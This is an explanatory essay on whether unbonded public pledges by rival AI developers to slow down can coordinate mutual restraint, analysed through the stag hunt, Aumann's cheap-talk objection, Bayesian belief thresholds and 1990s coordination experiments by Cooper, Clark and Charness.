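# Whether costless public safety pledges can coordinate rival AI developers on mutual restraint

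## The stag hunt, costless messages and AI safety pledges

Companies that build the most capable AI systems often say publicly that they would slow down, or keep safeguards they could otherwise drop, if their competitors did the same. They usually sign no contract, put up no money and appoint nobody to check whether they comply. If several developers make such pledges, do the pledges change what any of them does?

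Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offered a promise of this kind in a blog post on June 4, 2026. The post warned that AI systems might soon design and build their own successors with little human input, as reported in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, quotes Anthropic as saying "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", on condition that other leading developers did so too and in a way that others could verify. Fortune (2026) adds that several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, would have to agree to stop on the same terms.

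Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Game theorists use two simple models, the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, to argue about promises like Anthropic's.

### Two games that differ in one number

Suppose two developers each choose once, without seeing the other's choice, between restraint (keeping safeguards and a slower pace) and racing (dropping safeguards to move faster). Each of the four possible outcomes has a payoff for each developer, which is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that developer. It counts everything the developer cares about, including revenue and the chance that somebody's system does serious damage.

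Economists predict the outcome of such a game by looking for a Nash equilibrium. A Nobel Prize (2018) background paper defines it as a combination of strategies, one for each player, in which each player's strategy is optimal against the others', so no player can do better by changing strategy alone. A Nash equilibrium can still be bad for every player, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the developer's payoff and the second is the rival's.

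| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 12 |
| **Developer races** | 12, 0 | 7, 7 |

A developer gets a higher payoff from racing whatever its rival does. Racing yields 12 rather than 9 if the rival restrains itself, and 7 rather than 0 if the rival races. The rival has the same payoffs, so both race and get 7 each. This is the only Nash equilibrium, although both would prefer the 9 each would get from mutual restraint.

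Now lower the lone racer's payoff from 12 to 8 and leave every other number alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer restrains** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Developer races** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A developer that expects its rival to restrain does best to restrain too, for a payoff of 9 rather than 8. If it expects its rival to race, it does best to race, for a payoff of 7 rather than 0. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both Nash equilibria. A split outcome is not, because each developer would have done better by matching the other's choice.

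The economist Robert Aumann used these payoffs in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), and much of the later work on promises starts from them. In *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (2000), Charness made the same kind of change with laboratory subjects, turning a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by raising the lone defector's payoff from 80 to 120 Spanish pesetas.

The stag hunt is named after a story that Skyrms tells in *The Stag Hunt*. Hunters have no chance of bagging a deer alone but a good chance together, while anyone can hunt hare with the same prospects whatever the others do. In Aumann's version, hunting small game pays more when the other hunter waits for the stag, because, as Farrell and Rabin (1996) explain in *Cheap Talk*, there is then no competition for the rabbits. A developer therefore gets 8 for racing alone but only 7 for racing against another racer. Because of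 this one-point difference, a developer planning to race would still like its rival to hold back, and Aumann's case against trusting promises in this game depends on that preference.

The two games are easy to confuse because a developer that slows down alone gets 0 in both tables. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, and signatories acknowledged that no single lab could ease off by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* described this as the classic prisoner's dilemma, but it could just as well be a stag hunt, since the fear of slowing down alone fits both games. The games differ in a developer's best response to a rival that has slowed down. Racing yields 12 in the prisoner's dilemma but 8 in the stag hunt, while slowing down too yields 9 in both.

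A verbal description seldom settles which game the parties are playing. Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) match races for capability to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt in *GT-HARMBENCH*, a test of how language models behave in such games. They also had a language model compare 604 multi-party AI risks with six standard games, and the average risk fitted three of them. Which game AI developers are in remains open to dispute. The stag hunt is the more interesting case for a pledge, because in the prisoner's dilemma even a developer that fully believed its rival's promise would do better by racing.

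### How sure a developer has to be

In the stag hunt the right choice depends on what the rival will do, and the developer has to guess. Let p be the probability, in the developer's own estimate, that the rival will restrain. The rival then races with probability 1 − p, and the developer can work out what each choice is worth on average:

- Restraint: 9p + 0(1 − p) = 9p
- Racing: 8p + 7(1 − p) = 7 + p

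Restraint is at least as good a bet as racing when 9p ≥ 7 + p, which simplifies to p ≥ 7/8, or 87.5%. This minimum probability that the other side will also choose restraint is the threshold belief.

The threshold is high because a developer loses much more by wrongly restraining than by wrongly racing. If it restrains while its rival races, it gets 0 instead of 7, a loss of 7 points, but if it races while its rival restrains, it gets 8 instead of 9, a loss of only 1. Restraint is therefore worthwhile only if the odds that the rival will also restrain are at least seven to one.

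If a developer puts the chance that its rival will restrain at exactly 7/8, restraining and racing have the same expected payoff. This creates a third Nash equilibrium, in which each developer chooses at random and restrains with probability 7/8. It is unstable, because a developer would always restrain if it trusted its rival slightly more and always race if it trusted it slightly less. That leaves the equilibria in which both restrain or both race, which game theorists compare in two ways.

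Both developers restraining is the payoff-dominant equilibrium, meaning that it is better for every player than any other stable outcome. It gives each developer 9, while both racing gives each 7. Both racing is the risk-dominant equilibrium. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, that is the stable outcome in which each player takes the action they would choose if the other were equally likely to restrain or race. When p is one half, restraint has an expected payoff of 4.5 and racing 7.5, so the developer races. Racing is risk-dominant whenever the threshold belief is above one half, and here it is far above.

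Theorists have not agreed on whether payoff dominance or risk dominance should determine which equilibrium players choose. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's 1988 theory of equilibrium selection gave weight to both. Charness recounts that by 1995 Harsanyi had decided to use risk dominance alone and credited Aumann's arguments for the change.

Stag hunts can require very different amounts of trust. In one of Charness's experimental games, the lone cooperator receives the equivalent of 5 instead of 0, so a player who trusts wrongly loses 2 points and the threshold drops to 2/3. Charness also gives an example in which the lone cooperator gets 6.9. A player who trusts wrongly then loses only a tenth of a point, the threshold is 1/11, and mutual cooperation is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant. A developer that would lose little by slowing down alone could therefore do so with little confidence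 that its rival would follow, whereas with Aumann's numbers it would need to be nearly certain.

The developer also needs to believe that its rival puts the developer's chance of restraining at 7/8 or more, because the rival makes the same calculation and won't restrain otherwise. Even a well-intentioned developer may therefore race because it doubts that its rival trusts it.

### What a pledge leaves out

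In the next version of the game, the developers can speak before they choose. Economists call a message cheap talk when it is costless to send, binds nobody and does not change the payoffs. Farrell and Rabin add that nobody can verify it. Even an honest statement of intent is cheap talk if nothing backs it. Farrell and Rabin stress that cheap talk can still have consequences, because a listener who acts on a message can leave both sides better or worse off even though the payoff table stays the same.

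In the stag hunt, a costless promise of restraint can work only by raising p, the probability a developer assigns to its rival restraining. A promise can raise p considerably without changing what the developer does. If the developer initially puts p at 60%, restraint is worth 5.4 to it and racing 7.6, so it plans to race. If the rival's promise raises p to 80%, the developer still races, because restraint is worth 7.2 and racing 7.8. If the promise instead raises p to 90%, restraint is worth 8.1 and racing 7.9, so the developer switches to restraint.

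Public statements by AI companies fit the definition of cheap talk closely but not perfectly, because companies have reputations to protect. An unbonded pledge is a public promise with no deposit, contract, penalty or verification attached, so a company that breaks one risks only its reputation. A good reputation can help a company recruit. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice, and he calls the wider effect a "Race to the Top" (Amodei, 2026). A company with such employees has a reason to keep its word, but nobody has fixed in advance how much it would lose by breaking it.

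A deposit, unlike a costless pledge, changes the payoffs. If each developer gives a third party 2 points that it forfeits by racing, then racing is worth 2 points less whatever the rival does, and the threshold belief falls from 7/8 to 5/8. With a deposit of more than 7 points, restraint is the better choice even for a developer certain that its rival will race, so the promise that goes with the deposit hardly matters.

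A contract can have the same effect, since a court may award damages against the side that breaks it. But competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk violating antitrust law. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) reports that Amodei has proposed that the US government grant leading labs waivers. That proposal concerns binding, or at least coordinated, arrangements. A company needs no waiver to announce its own intentions, which is part of the appeal of a pledge.

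Verification instead lets outsiders see whether a developer is keeping its commitment. Inspection alone does not lower the payoff from racing, but it lets a rival see a breach while it is happening and respond. In the table, the rival finds out only after both have chosen. Anthropic has taken a step in this direction by committing to admit outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Amodei reports that the first have begun work. How much outsiders can learn from such an arrangement depends on who sets its terms. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution, quoted by Huamani and Chan, said that until companies settle and publish the measures they are committing to, independent auditing would be a "voluntarily-provided, company-controlled" move.

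A law goes further than any of these because it applies even to developers that promised nothing, and a company cannot exempt itself by announcing a new policy. Amodei's essay outlines legislation that would include limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, and separately lists what Anthropic has done voluntarily.

Anthropic's statement of June 2026 is an unbonded pledge by this standard. It mentions verification only as a feature of a future arrangement that others would have to join. It puts nothing at stake if Anthropic later decides otherwise, and the verb "expect" allows for that change.

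### Two expectations about talk

Economists have held opposite views of what such a statement should achieve, an inconsistency that Farrell and Rabin complained about in 1996. Some ask why anyone would tell the truth when messages are costless. On this view, a developer in the stag hunt who plans to race would make the same promise as one who plans to restrain, so the rival should ignore the promise and leave p unchanged. Aumann reached that conclusion for the payoffs used here.

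Other economists assume that players who can communicate will reach a Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on for everybody. If so, developers in a stag hunt would only need to talk, because each pledge would raise the other side's estimate of the chance of restraint above 7/8, and both would then restrain themselves. Farrell and Rabin rejected both views as too extreme.

An experiment can address this disagreement. Researchers can give people these payoffs, let some exchange promises while the others stay silent, and count how many in each group cooperate.

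## 1988 to 1996: the argument that a pledge of restraint carries no information

In the 1980s, game theorists had good reason to expect that talk would lead players to the better outcome of a stag hunt. In *Coalition-Proof Nash Equilibria I*, Bernheim, Peleg and Whinston (1987) considered players who can discuss their plans freely but cannot make binding commitments. They reasoned that an agreement between such players is meaningful only if it is self-enforcing. It must therefore be a Nash equilibrium, in which no player would gain by breaking the agreement alone. They added that even a Nash equilibrium can fail if a group of players would gain by agreeing on something else.

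Mutual restraint meets both conditions. A developer that breaks the agreement alone gets 8 rather than 9, and the two together cannot do better than 9 each. Mutual racing is also a Nash equilibrium, but the developers could agree to leave it and gain 2 points each. If they talk, one would expect them to settle on restraint and stay there. Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, describe this expectation as widely held. A developer may race only because it worries that the other will, and talking lets each reassure the other.

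### Farrell: one promise should be enough

The economist Joseph Farrell made this hope more precise. Farrell (1987) studied firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them. He found that costless talk helped them coordinate in part, but never completely if their interests conflicted at all. In *Communication, coordination and Nash equilibrium* (1988), he was more optimistic about games like the stag hunt. He suggested that a message from just one of the two players would be enough, according to *When Does Communication Improve Coordination?* (Ellingsen and Östling, 2009).

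Suppose one developer announces that it will restrain. If the rival believes the announcement, it does best to restrain too, because it gets 9 by restraining and 8 by racing. The first developer faces the same payoffs if it expects the rival to restrain, so it wants to do what it said. Farrell and Rabin later called a statement of intent self-committing if the sender would want to carry it out when the listener believed it. Such a message always describes the sender's part in a Nash equilibrium. They gave such messages their own name because talking changes the speaker's own incentives by changing what the speaker expects the listener to do.

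According to Crawford (2017), in *Non-Equilibrium Strategic Thinking and the Role of Abstract or Natural-Language Communication*, Farrell also showed in the same 1988 paper that even unlimited conversation does not guarantee an equilibrium, unless the theorist assumes from the outset that the players are in equilibrium in the larger game that includes the conversation. That assumption comes close to presupposing the equilibrium that the conversation is supposed to produce.

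### Aumann's objection

Farrell's reasoning depends on the rival believing the announcement, and Aumann asked why it should. His argument appeared in print in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* in 1990, but it must have circulated earlier, since Farrell's 1988 paper already contains a reply to it. Applied to developers, it has five premises:

1. A developer that plans to restrain wants its rival to restrain, because it then gets 9 rather than 0.
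2. A developer that plans to race also wants its rival to restrain, because it then gets 8 rather than 7.
3. A pledge of restraint costs nothing, and if it affects the rival at all, it makes the rival more likely to restrain.
4. Every developer says whatever brings it the highest payoff.
5. The rival knows all of this.

Developers of both kinds will therefore pledge restraint. The rival can predict this, so it cannot tell from a pledge which kind of developer made it. Aumann concluded that an agreement on the better equilibrium "conveys no information about what the players will do". Clark and colleagues imagine the listener thinking "He would say that anyway". The rival can learn from the pledge that the developer wants the rival to show restraint, but it could have read that from the payoff table.

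A developer that plans to restrain gains 9 points if it persuades the rival to restrain too, while one that plans to race gains only 1. This difference does not help the honest developer, because even a 1-point gain gives the racing developer a reason to send a costless pledge.

In Farrell and Rabin's terms, the pledge is self-committing but not self-signalling. A self-signalling message is a statement of intent that the sender wants believed only if it is true. They illustrate the problem with a job applicant who knows her own ability and wants the better-paid, more demanding post whether or not she can do it well. She will claim high ability in either case, so the employer learns nothing from the claim. Similarly, a developer that intends to race still wants its rivals to believe its pledge of restraint, although the pledge describes a plan rather than a fact about the developer.

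Whether a pledge is self-signalling depends only on the payoff from racing alone. The table below varies that payoff and keeps the others at 9, 7 and 0.

| Payoff from racing alone | What a would-be racer wants its rival to do | Is a pledge of restraint self-committing? | Is it self-signalling? | Threshold belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Race | Yes | Yes | 70% |
| 7 | Either | Yes | Borderline | 78% |
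| 8 | Restrain | Yes | No | 87.5% |
| 12 | Restrain | No | No | None: racing is always better |

If racing alone yields 6, a developer that plans to race prefers that its rival race too, so a false pledge would hurt it. If racing alone yields 7, the developer gets the same whatever the rival does and has no motive to mislead. If it yields 8, the developer does better when the rival holds back, so it has a motive to mislead. Charness calls such a game an Aumann game, here meaning a stag hunt in which a player strictly prefers the other to cooperate even when planning to defect. A yield of 12 makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, where a developer would break its pledge even if it were sure that the rival believed it.

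Farrell and Aumann therefore disagree only about the row with the payoff of 8. According to Lo's *Language and Coordination Games* (2007), Farrell thought listeners should believe a self-committing statement, while Aumann held that a statement must also be self-signalling to guarantee coordination.

### Ignoring messages is always an equilibrium

Aumann's argument is easy to confuse with a more general fact about cheap talk. If the rival ignores everything the developer says, the developer has no reason to choose its words with care, and they may bear no relation to what it will do. If they don't, the rival is right to ignore them. Neither side can gain by behaving differently, so this is an equilibrium. Game theorists call it a babbling equilibrium, and Farrell and Rabin explain that every game with cheap talk has one.

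An equilibrium in which listeners ignore what they are told exists even where nobody has any reason to lie. Farrell and Rabin describe two colleagues who want to eat dinner together and can choose among several restaurants. If one names a restaurant, the other could in theory treat the remark as meaningless. Farrell and Rabin think this is absurd for people who share a language. Listeners ordinarily start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

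In Aumann's argument, the rival understands the pledge but asks why the developer would want it to believe the pledge. The developer would want this whether or not it planned to show restraint, so the pledge does not help the rival tell which plan the developer has. The objection that real people do not babble, or talk meaninglessly, therefore does not defeat the argument.

The stag hunt with talk also has a trusting equilibrium, in which the developer pledges restraint and keeps its word, and the rival believes it and restrains too. Both get 9, while a developer that pledged and then raced would get 8. Aumann's claim is about whether a pledge gives a rival in doubt any reason to stop doubting. This equilibrium does not refute it, because nobody in it plans to race and the rival has nothing to find out. Charness considers both Aumann's view and the opposite one internally consistent, since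 each depends on what the players believe about each other.

### How many would-be racers would have to stay silent

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much a pledge should change the rival's mind. Let r be the probability, before anyone speaks, that the developer means to restrain. Assume that every developer that means to restrain says so, and let q be the share of would-be racers that make the same pledge. After hearing a pledge, the rival should believe that the developer will restrain with probability

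r / (r + (1 − r)q)

Suppose the rival starts out 60% confident that the developer will show restraint, so r = 60%. If every would-be racer pledges, q is 1 and the formula gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4) = 60%, so the pledge leaves the rival's estimate unchanged, as Aumann said. The rival would need to be 87.5% confident before restraint became the better bet, so it races.

The pledge raises belief to 7/8 only if q is at most 3/14, or about 21%. At least 79% of would-be racers must therefore decline to pledge, even though pledging would not lower their payoff and might raise it by a point. Suppose that 60 of 100 developers intend to restrain and 40 intend to race. If 8 of the 40 pledged falsely, 60 of the 68 pledges would be honest, or 88%, and the rival could act on them. With 9 false pledges, the honest share would fall to 87%, just below the 87.5% threshold.

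The requirement depends heavily on how much the rival trusted the developer to begin with:

| Belief before the pledge | Share of would-be racers that must decline to pledge |
|---|---|
| 40% | 90% |
| 50% | 86% |
| 60% | 79% |
| 70% | 67% |
| 80% | 43% |
| 87.5% | 0% |

A pledge can therefore work most easily between developers that already trust each other a good deal. Where trust is low, a pledge is useful only if nearly all the developers that would otherwise race hold back.

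A pledge is weaker evidence of restraint when some honest developers stay silent. It can raise a 60% starting belief to the 7/8 threshold only if honest developers pledge at least 4.7 times as often as dishonest ones. If only half of the developers that intend to restrain say so, perhaps because their lawyers advise against it, the threshold can be met only if no more than 11% of would-be racers pledge.

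In the version of the game where a developer that restrains alone gets 5 instead of 0, the threshold falls to 2/3. Starting again from 60%, only a quarter of would-be racers would have to decline to pledge for belief to reach it. But if all of them pledge, belief stays at 60% and the rival still races.

### Harsanyi's change of mind

Aumann's argument changed the views of one of the founders of equilibrium selection. In their 1988 theory, Harsanyi and Selten gave payoff dominance priority in two-player games like this one, which meant that rational players would choose mutual restraint even without talking. Clark and colleagues see Aumann's influence in a passage where Harsanyi and Selten warn that "Free communication among the players in itself may not help". Harsanyi and Selten wrote that anyone who thinks rational players should reach the payoff-dominant equilibrium must build that into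 the definition of rationality.

By 1995, risk dominance had become Harsanyi's only criterion for choosing between equilibria. In *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information* (1995), he proposed measuring how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, using those measures to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selecting the most probable one. With Aumann's payoffs, the result is mutual racing.

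Harsanyi's change of mind is strong evidence that theorists found the argument persuasive, but weak evidence about how people behave. He was deciding what to count as rational, and he could have been right even if real players kept trusting each other's promises.

### Deciding before or after speaking

Farrell replied that Aumann's criticism is "compelling" if a player chooses its move before its message, but that "matters are rather unclear" if the player chooses the message first.

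In the Bayesian example, the developer has already decided whether to restrain or race when it speaks, and its pledge either reveals or hides that plan. If the developer instead pledges restraint before deciding, its best choice depends on how likely it thinks the rival is to restrain as a result. If it puts that chance above the threshold of 7/8, it does best to keep its word, even if it made the pledge hoping to deceive the rival.

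If the developer instead puts the chance that its rival will restrain at only 50%, it does better to race, for an expected payoff of 7.5. The pledge was still worth making if the rival would otherwise have raced for certain, because the developer would then have expected only 7. In this game, then, developers that are free to change their plans break their pledges because they expect rivals to doubt them, and their racing justifies that doubt. If they expect rivals to believe them, they keep their pledges, and the belief is justified too. The payoffs do not determine which of these will happen, so Farrell's word "unclear" seems right.

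A defender of Aumann can answer that the order of a developer's private thoughts should not matter, because the rival cannot observe it and a developer that has decided to race can change its mind until it acts. I think this answer works for plans that are easy to revise.

It works less well for a developer that has already committed its staff and computers to a faster schedule, because that developer chose its move before sending its message. Charness later tested the effect of this order in the laboratory and found that subjects coordinated less well when the sender had to act before writing the message.

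Rivals who decide early can still coordinate if each can see the other's decision. *Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games with Planned Actions and Scouting* (2026) models a stag hunt in which each hunter prepares either stag gear or rabbit nets, then inspects the other's equipment from a distance. A hunter who notices a mismatch can make a noise that scares off all the game and forces both to start again. If hunters occasionally make mistakes, the probability that they end up hunting stag together approaches one as inspection becomes more accurate and the loss from starting again shrinks, even when hunting rabbits is risk-dominant. The result depends on each hunter's power to veto the hunt. A developer that hears only a pledge can neither inspect its rival's preparations nor force both to start again.

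### Why Farrell and Rabin still expected talk to help

By 1996 Farrell and Rabin accepted that a promise to hunt stag is not self-signalling, but they still suspected that "cheap talk will do a good deal" to bring the hunters together, though they offered no proof. They also gave a parallel from business, which is closer to a conditional safety pledge than the hunting story is.

Two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, and both would earn more if both produced less. One tells the other it will cut its output if the other does the same. Farrell and Rabin interpret this as a plan to keep output low until one of them cheats, and then return to the old level. If the firms care enough about future profits, the plan is an equilibrium, so the proposal is self-committing. It is not self-signalling, because a firm that means to cheat also profits for a while from its competitor's restraint.

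By Aumann's reasoning, a proposal between two competing firms to cooperate on prices should have no effect, and regulators could safely ignore it. Yet antitrust law disapproves of competitors discussing prices, and Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law. The parallel with AI developers is limited because the firms meet repeatedly and can punish each other for cheating, whereas the developers in the payoff table choose only once. Farrell and Rabin also note that the proposal would become self-signalling if the punishment left a firm that cheated sufficiently worse off than if the firms had never tried to cooperate.

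Crawford objects to a different part of the argument. He thinks Aumann treats the players' beliefs as already fixed on one equilibrium, even though a stag hunt is difficult only because the players are uncertain about each other. Few people will assume that a promise influences nobody just because a liar could have made it, and rationality does not require them to.

### If some senders dislike lying

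Aumann's fourth premise, that developers say whatever gives them the highest payoff, fails if some of them dislike lying, and the dislike need not be very strong. A developer that plans to race gains most from a false pledge when the pledge turns a rival that would certainly have raced into one that certainly restrains. Its payoff then rises from 7 to 8, so it will not make the pledge if its dislike of lying outweighs one point. In other stag hunts with the same payoffs for mutual restraint and mutual racing, the gain from lying is still below 2 points, because the payoff from racing alone must be less than the 9 points from mutual restraint.

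A preference for honesty that only breaks ties would not be enough by itself to make a pledge informative, because a developer that plans to race cares what it pledges if it expects the pledge to have any effect. Ellingsen and Östling assume only this weak preference, but they also assume limits on how far players reason about each other.

How many senders dislike lying is an empirical question that can't be settled by Aumann's logic. Farrell and Rabin remark that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory implies they should. But a few honest would-be racers are not enough to sway a rival that starts out 60% confident that the sender will hold back. If half of the would-be racers refused to lie and the other half pledged, a pledge would raise that confidence only to 75%, and the rival would still race.

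## 1990 to 2000: the first laboratory tests

In the 1990s economists ran three sets of experiments in which students played stag hunts for money, some after announcing what they intended to do and others without any announcement.

In all three experiments, the players were anonymous and changed partners from round to round. Crawford (1998), in *A Survey of Experiments on Communication via Cheap Talk*, explains that experimenters do this to limit the effects of repeated interaction, because they want to test theories about a single encounter. Experimenters also give the actions neutral names, such as A and B. Below, "cooperate" means choosing the action that pays both players best if both choose it, as restraint does for the developers. The other action is the safe one, because it never brings the lowest payoff. A pair reaches the efficient outcome when both cooperate, and a mismatch when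 only one does.

### One speaker or two

In *Communication in coordination games*, Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992) used a stag hunt in which the safe choice earns the same whatever the other player does. Payoffs are in points, with the player's own listed first.

| Cooper game | Partner cooperates | Partner plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 1,000, 1,000 | 0, 800 |
| **Player plays safe** | 800, 0 | 800, 800 |

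If a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability p, cooperating is worth 1,000p on average and playing safe is worth 800, so cooperating is the better choice only when p is above 80%. Some pairs chose without communicating. In other pairs, one player announced an intention (a one-way message) or both did so at the same time (two-way messages). The published figures cover the last 11 of each session's 22 rounds. In those rounds, both players cooperated in 0% of pairs without messages, 53% with one-way messages and 90% with two-way messages.

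Crawford thinks messages work here by reassuring the players. Two-way messages reassure both, but a one-way message reassures only the receiver, and the sender still has to guess whether the receiver believed it.

Charness later obtained the data for the first 11 rounds, which suggest that the sender's guess was hard. Receivers cooperated after 82% of one-way promises, barely above the threshold, so a sender who promised and then cooperated could expect 820 points, against 800 for playing safe. Efficient play with one-way messages fell from 65% in those rounds to 53% in the later ones, as one might expect if some senders found the odds too close. With two-way messages, cooperating clearly earned more than playing safe, since at least nine players in ten must have cooperated for 90% of pairs to reach the efficient outcome.

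In some games, one-way messages work better than two-way messages. In the battle of the sexes, two people want to meet but prefer different places, so simultaneous announcements can conflict. Crawford reports that pairs playing this game coordinated 95% of the time with one-way messages, 55% with two-way messages and 41% with none. In games with an additional cooperative strategy, Cooper and colleagues found that two-way messages did not always reduce coordination failures.

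The 90% figure does not clearly refute Aumann, because his argument needs a game in which players gain from a false promise. In the Cooper game they gain nothing, since playing safe always pays 800. Crawford wrote that Aumann's logic "seems to extend" to this borderline case, and if it does, the result counts against Aumann. But a player with nothing to gain from lying may simply tell the truth, and even a faint dislike of lying would be enough to produce that. A proper test of Aumann's argument requires a game in which lying is profitable.

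### The same announcements in an Aumann game

Clark and colleagues ran that test at the University of Manchester with 160 students in eight sessions of 20. They held four sessions in 1994 and repeated all four in 1996 to check the results. Each session lasted ten rounds, and each student had a different partner in every round.

Half the sessions used the Cooper game. The other half used an Aumann game, which differs in two payoffs. Players who both play safe get 700 each instead of 800, and a player who plays safe against a cooperator gets 900 instead of 800. In half the sessions of each game, both players completed the sentence "I intend to choose" on a computer and saw each other's answer before choosing. The instructions made clear that they did not have to do what they announced.

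The table shows the share of pairs that reached each outcome over all ten rounds. The last row can be calculated from the other three and the payoffs.

| | Cooper game, silent | Cooper game, two-way messages | Aumann game, silent | Aumann game, two-way messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2% | 70% | 5.5% | 18.5% |
| Mismatch | 30% | 13.5% | 27% | 47% |
| Both play safe | 68% | 16.5% | 67.5% | 34.5% |
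| Average points per player | 684 | 886 | 649 | 638 |

In the Cooper game, talk raised the average player's earnings by about 200 points per round. In the Aumann game, it raised the share of cooperative choices from 19% to 42%, but average earnings fell by 11 points. Messages led more people to cooperate, but often only one player in a pair did so, and that player earned nothing. The loss is small and could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a gain.

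Students announced cooperation at similar rates in both games, about 86% of the time in the Cooper game and 81% in the Aumann game. When both players announced cooperation, both kept their word on 137 of 148 occasions in the Cooper game, but on only 32 of 130 in the Aumann game, about the rate expected if each student had chosen by tossing a coin.

When both players had promised to cooperate, the partner did so 96% of the time in the Cooper game and 50% of the time in the Aumann game. Trusting the partner was therefore worth an average of 963 points in the Cooper game, compared with 800 for playing safe. In the Aumann game it was worth 496, compared with 799 for playing safe. Clark and colleagues calculated that the most profitable policy against these students in the Aumann game was to announce cooperation every time and then play safe, as Aumann had predicted players would.

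Caution might explain part of the contrast, though. The two altered payoffs gave players a motive to mislead, but they also raised the confidence in a partner that a player needed in order to cooperate, from 80% to 87.5%. A student who was 85% confident would cooperate in the Cooper game and play safe in the Aumann game, without suspecting anyone of lying. Caution alone can't explain the result if students in the Aumann game began by expecting 96% of promises to hold, since 96% exceeds both thresholds. But a few cautious students who broke their word early on could have taught the others to expect broken promises.

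A cleaner experiment would add a motive to mislead without changing the threshold. It could pay a player who plays safe 850 points if the partner cooperates and 600 if the partner also plays safe. The threshold would stay at 80%, and a player who intends to play safe would gain 250 points by persuading the partner to cooperate.

### Removing the motive to lie

Clark and colleagues also ran two sessions, one silent and one with messages, of a game in which a false promise would hurt the player who made it. Playing safe paid 900 if both players did it but only 700 if the partner cooperated, so a promise to cooperate was self-signalling. A player had to be only 75% sure that the partner would cooperate to expect to earn as much by cooperating as by playing safe. If the motive to mislead were the only obstacle, messages should have worked better in this game than in any other.

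Students who had exchanged promises kept them 84% of the time, often enough to make trusting them worthwhile. But only about half of all announcements were cooperative, and in about 60% of pairs both players ended up playing safe. Mutual cooperation earned 1,000 points and mutual safe play earned 900, and many students used their announcements to agree to play safe. Clark and colleagues estimated that announcing cooperation would have been the better policy only if the payoff for both playing safe had been below about 850.

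McDaniel (2011), in *Coordination in games with incomplete information*, describes the Manchester results as inconclusive on whether credible messages are what cooperation needs. That is fair for this wider claim, but Aumann's was narrower, since he did not say that people would cooperate wherever promises were credible. The 84% is hard to explain by the motive to lie alone, because it is lower than the 96% in the Cooper game, where players had no positive reason to be truthful. However, it rests on just 25 pairs of promises.

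### Promises on paper in Barcelona

Charness learned of the Manchester experiment only after running most of his own, which involved 252 students at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona. In each pair, one student drawn at random marked on a slip of paper which action he or she intended to play, and the other received a blank slip. Everyone had the same black pen, so no one could tell who was sending. The instructions in Charness (1998), *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, make clear that the sender could then choose either action, whichever box he or she had ticked.

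Sessions lasted ten rounds. Partners and roles changed at random within groups of six, but the students did not know that rematching was limited to these groups. The payoffs were ten times Aumann's, in pesetas (about 150 to the dollar), except that Charness set a lone cooperator's payoff at 50, 10 or 0. The threshold beliefs in these three games are 67%, 86% and 87.5%, respectively.

When the sender wrote a message before choosing an action, 86% of pairs reached the efficient outcome, compared with 16% without messages. Senders promised to cooperate 95% of the time and kept 94% of those promises. With Aumann's exact payoffs, students earned an average of 84 pesetas a round with messages and 67 without. Those without messages would have earned more, 70 pesetas each, if they had all chosen the safe action. They also tried to cooperate less often over time, and the share of pairs reaching the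 efficient outcome fell from between 25% and 35% in the early rounds to about 10% later.

The size of the risk had little effect on students who could send messages. They cooperated in 90% of choices when a lone cooperator's payoff was 50, 92% when it was 10, and 91% when it was 0. This weakens the suggestion that a higher threshold alone made the promises fail in Manchester, at least if students there behave like those in Barcelona.

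Students might have treated the signed-looking slips of paper as contracts, so Charness had 18 students play a prisoner's dilemma with the same slips. Senders announced cooperation in 71 of 90 rounds (79%) but cooperated in only 7 of those 71. Receivers cooperated hardly more often, and about 10% of all choices were cooperative. The students were therefore quite willing to lie on paper when they gained by it.

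### When the sender had already acted

Charness also tested Farrell's reply that Aumann's argument is compelling only if a player decides on a move before choosing a message. In six groups of six, senders had to fill in their decision sheets before they received the message form, and receivers knew this. A player who cooperated alone earned 10 pesetas. Efficient outcomes dropped to 38%.

Senders behaved much as Aumann predicted. Of the 95 who had already played safe, 63 announced that they had cooperated. An announcement of cooperation raised the chance that the sender had cooperated from 47% to 57%, well short of the receiver's 86% threshold.

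The remaining third of these senders told the truth. When a sender admitted to having played safe, the receiver nearly always played safe too, and so avoided being left with 10 pesetas. Mismatches made up 18% of outcomes, about half the rate without messages. Although announcements of cooperation were poor evidence, admissions of playing safe were very reliable because no sender had a reason to make a false one.

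It is hard to say whether talk still helped cooperation when the action came first. The 38% is much higher than the 16% without talk, but results varied widely among the six groups. Two cooperated almost throughout, two soon stopped almost entirely, and two were still mixed after ten rounds. One group, in which every promise was true and every receiver believed it, produced 30 of the 68 efficient outcomes.

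Students in the same group influence one another, so the cautious test treats each group as a single observation. With that test, Charness could barely distinguish acting first from writing first (p = 0.05) and could not distinguish acting first from silence. Treating every choice as independent gives a clear difference from silence, but the choices were not independent. A compromise test, using only the third round, gives p-values of 0.06 for efficient outcomes and 0.19 for cooperative choices.

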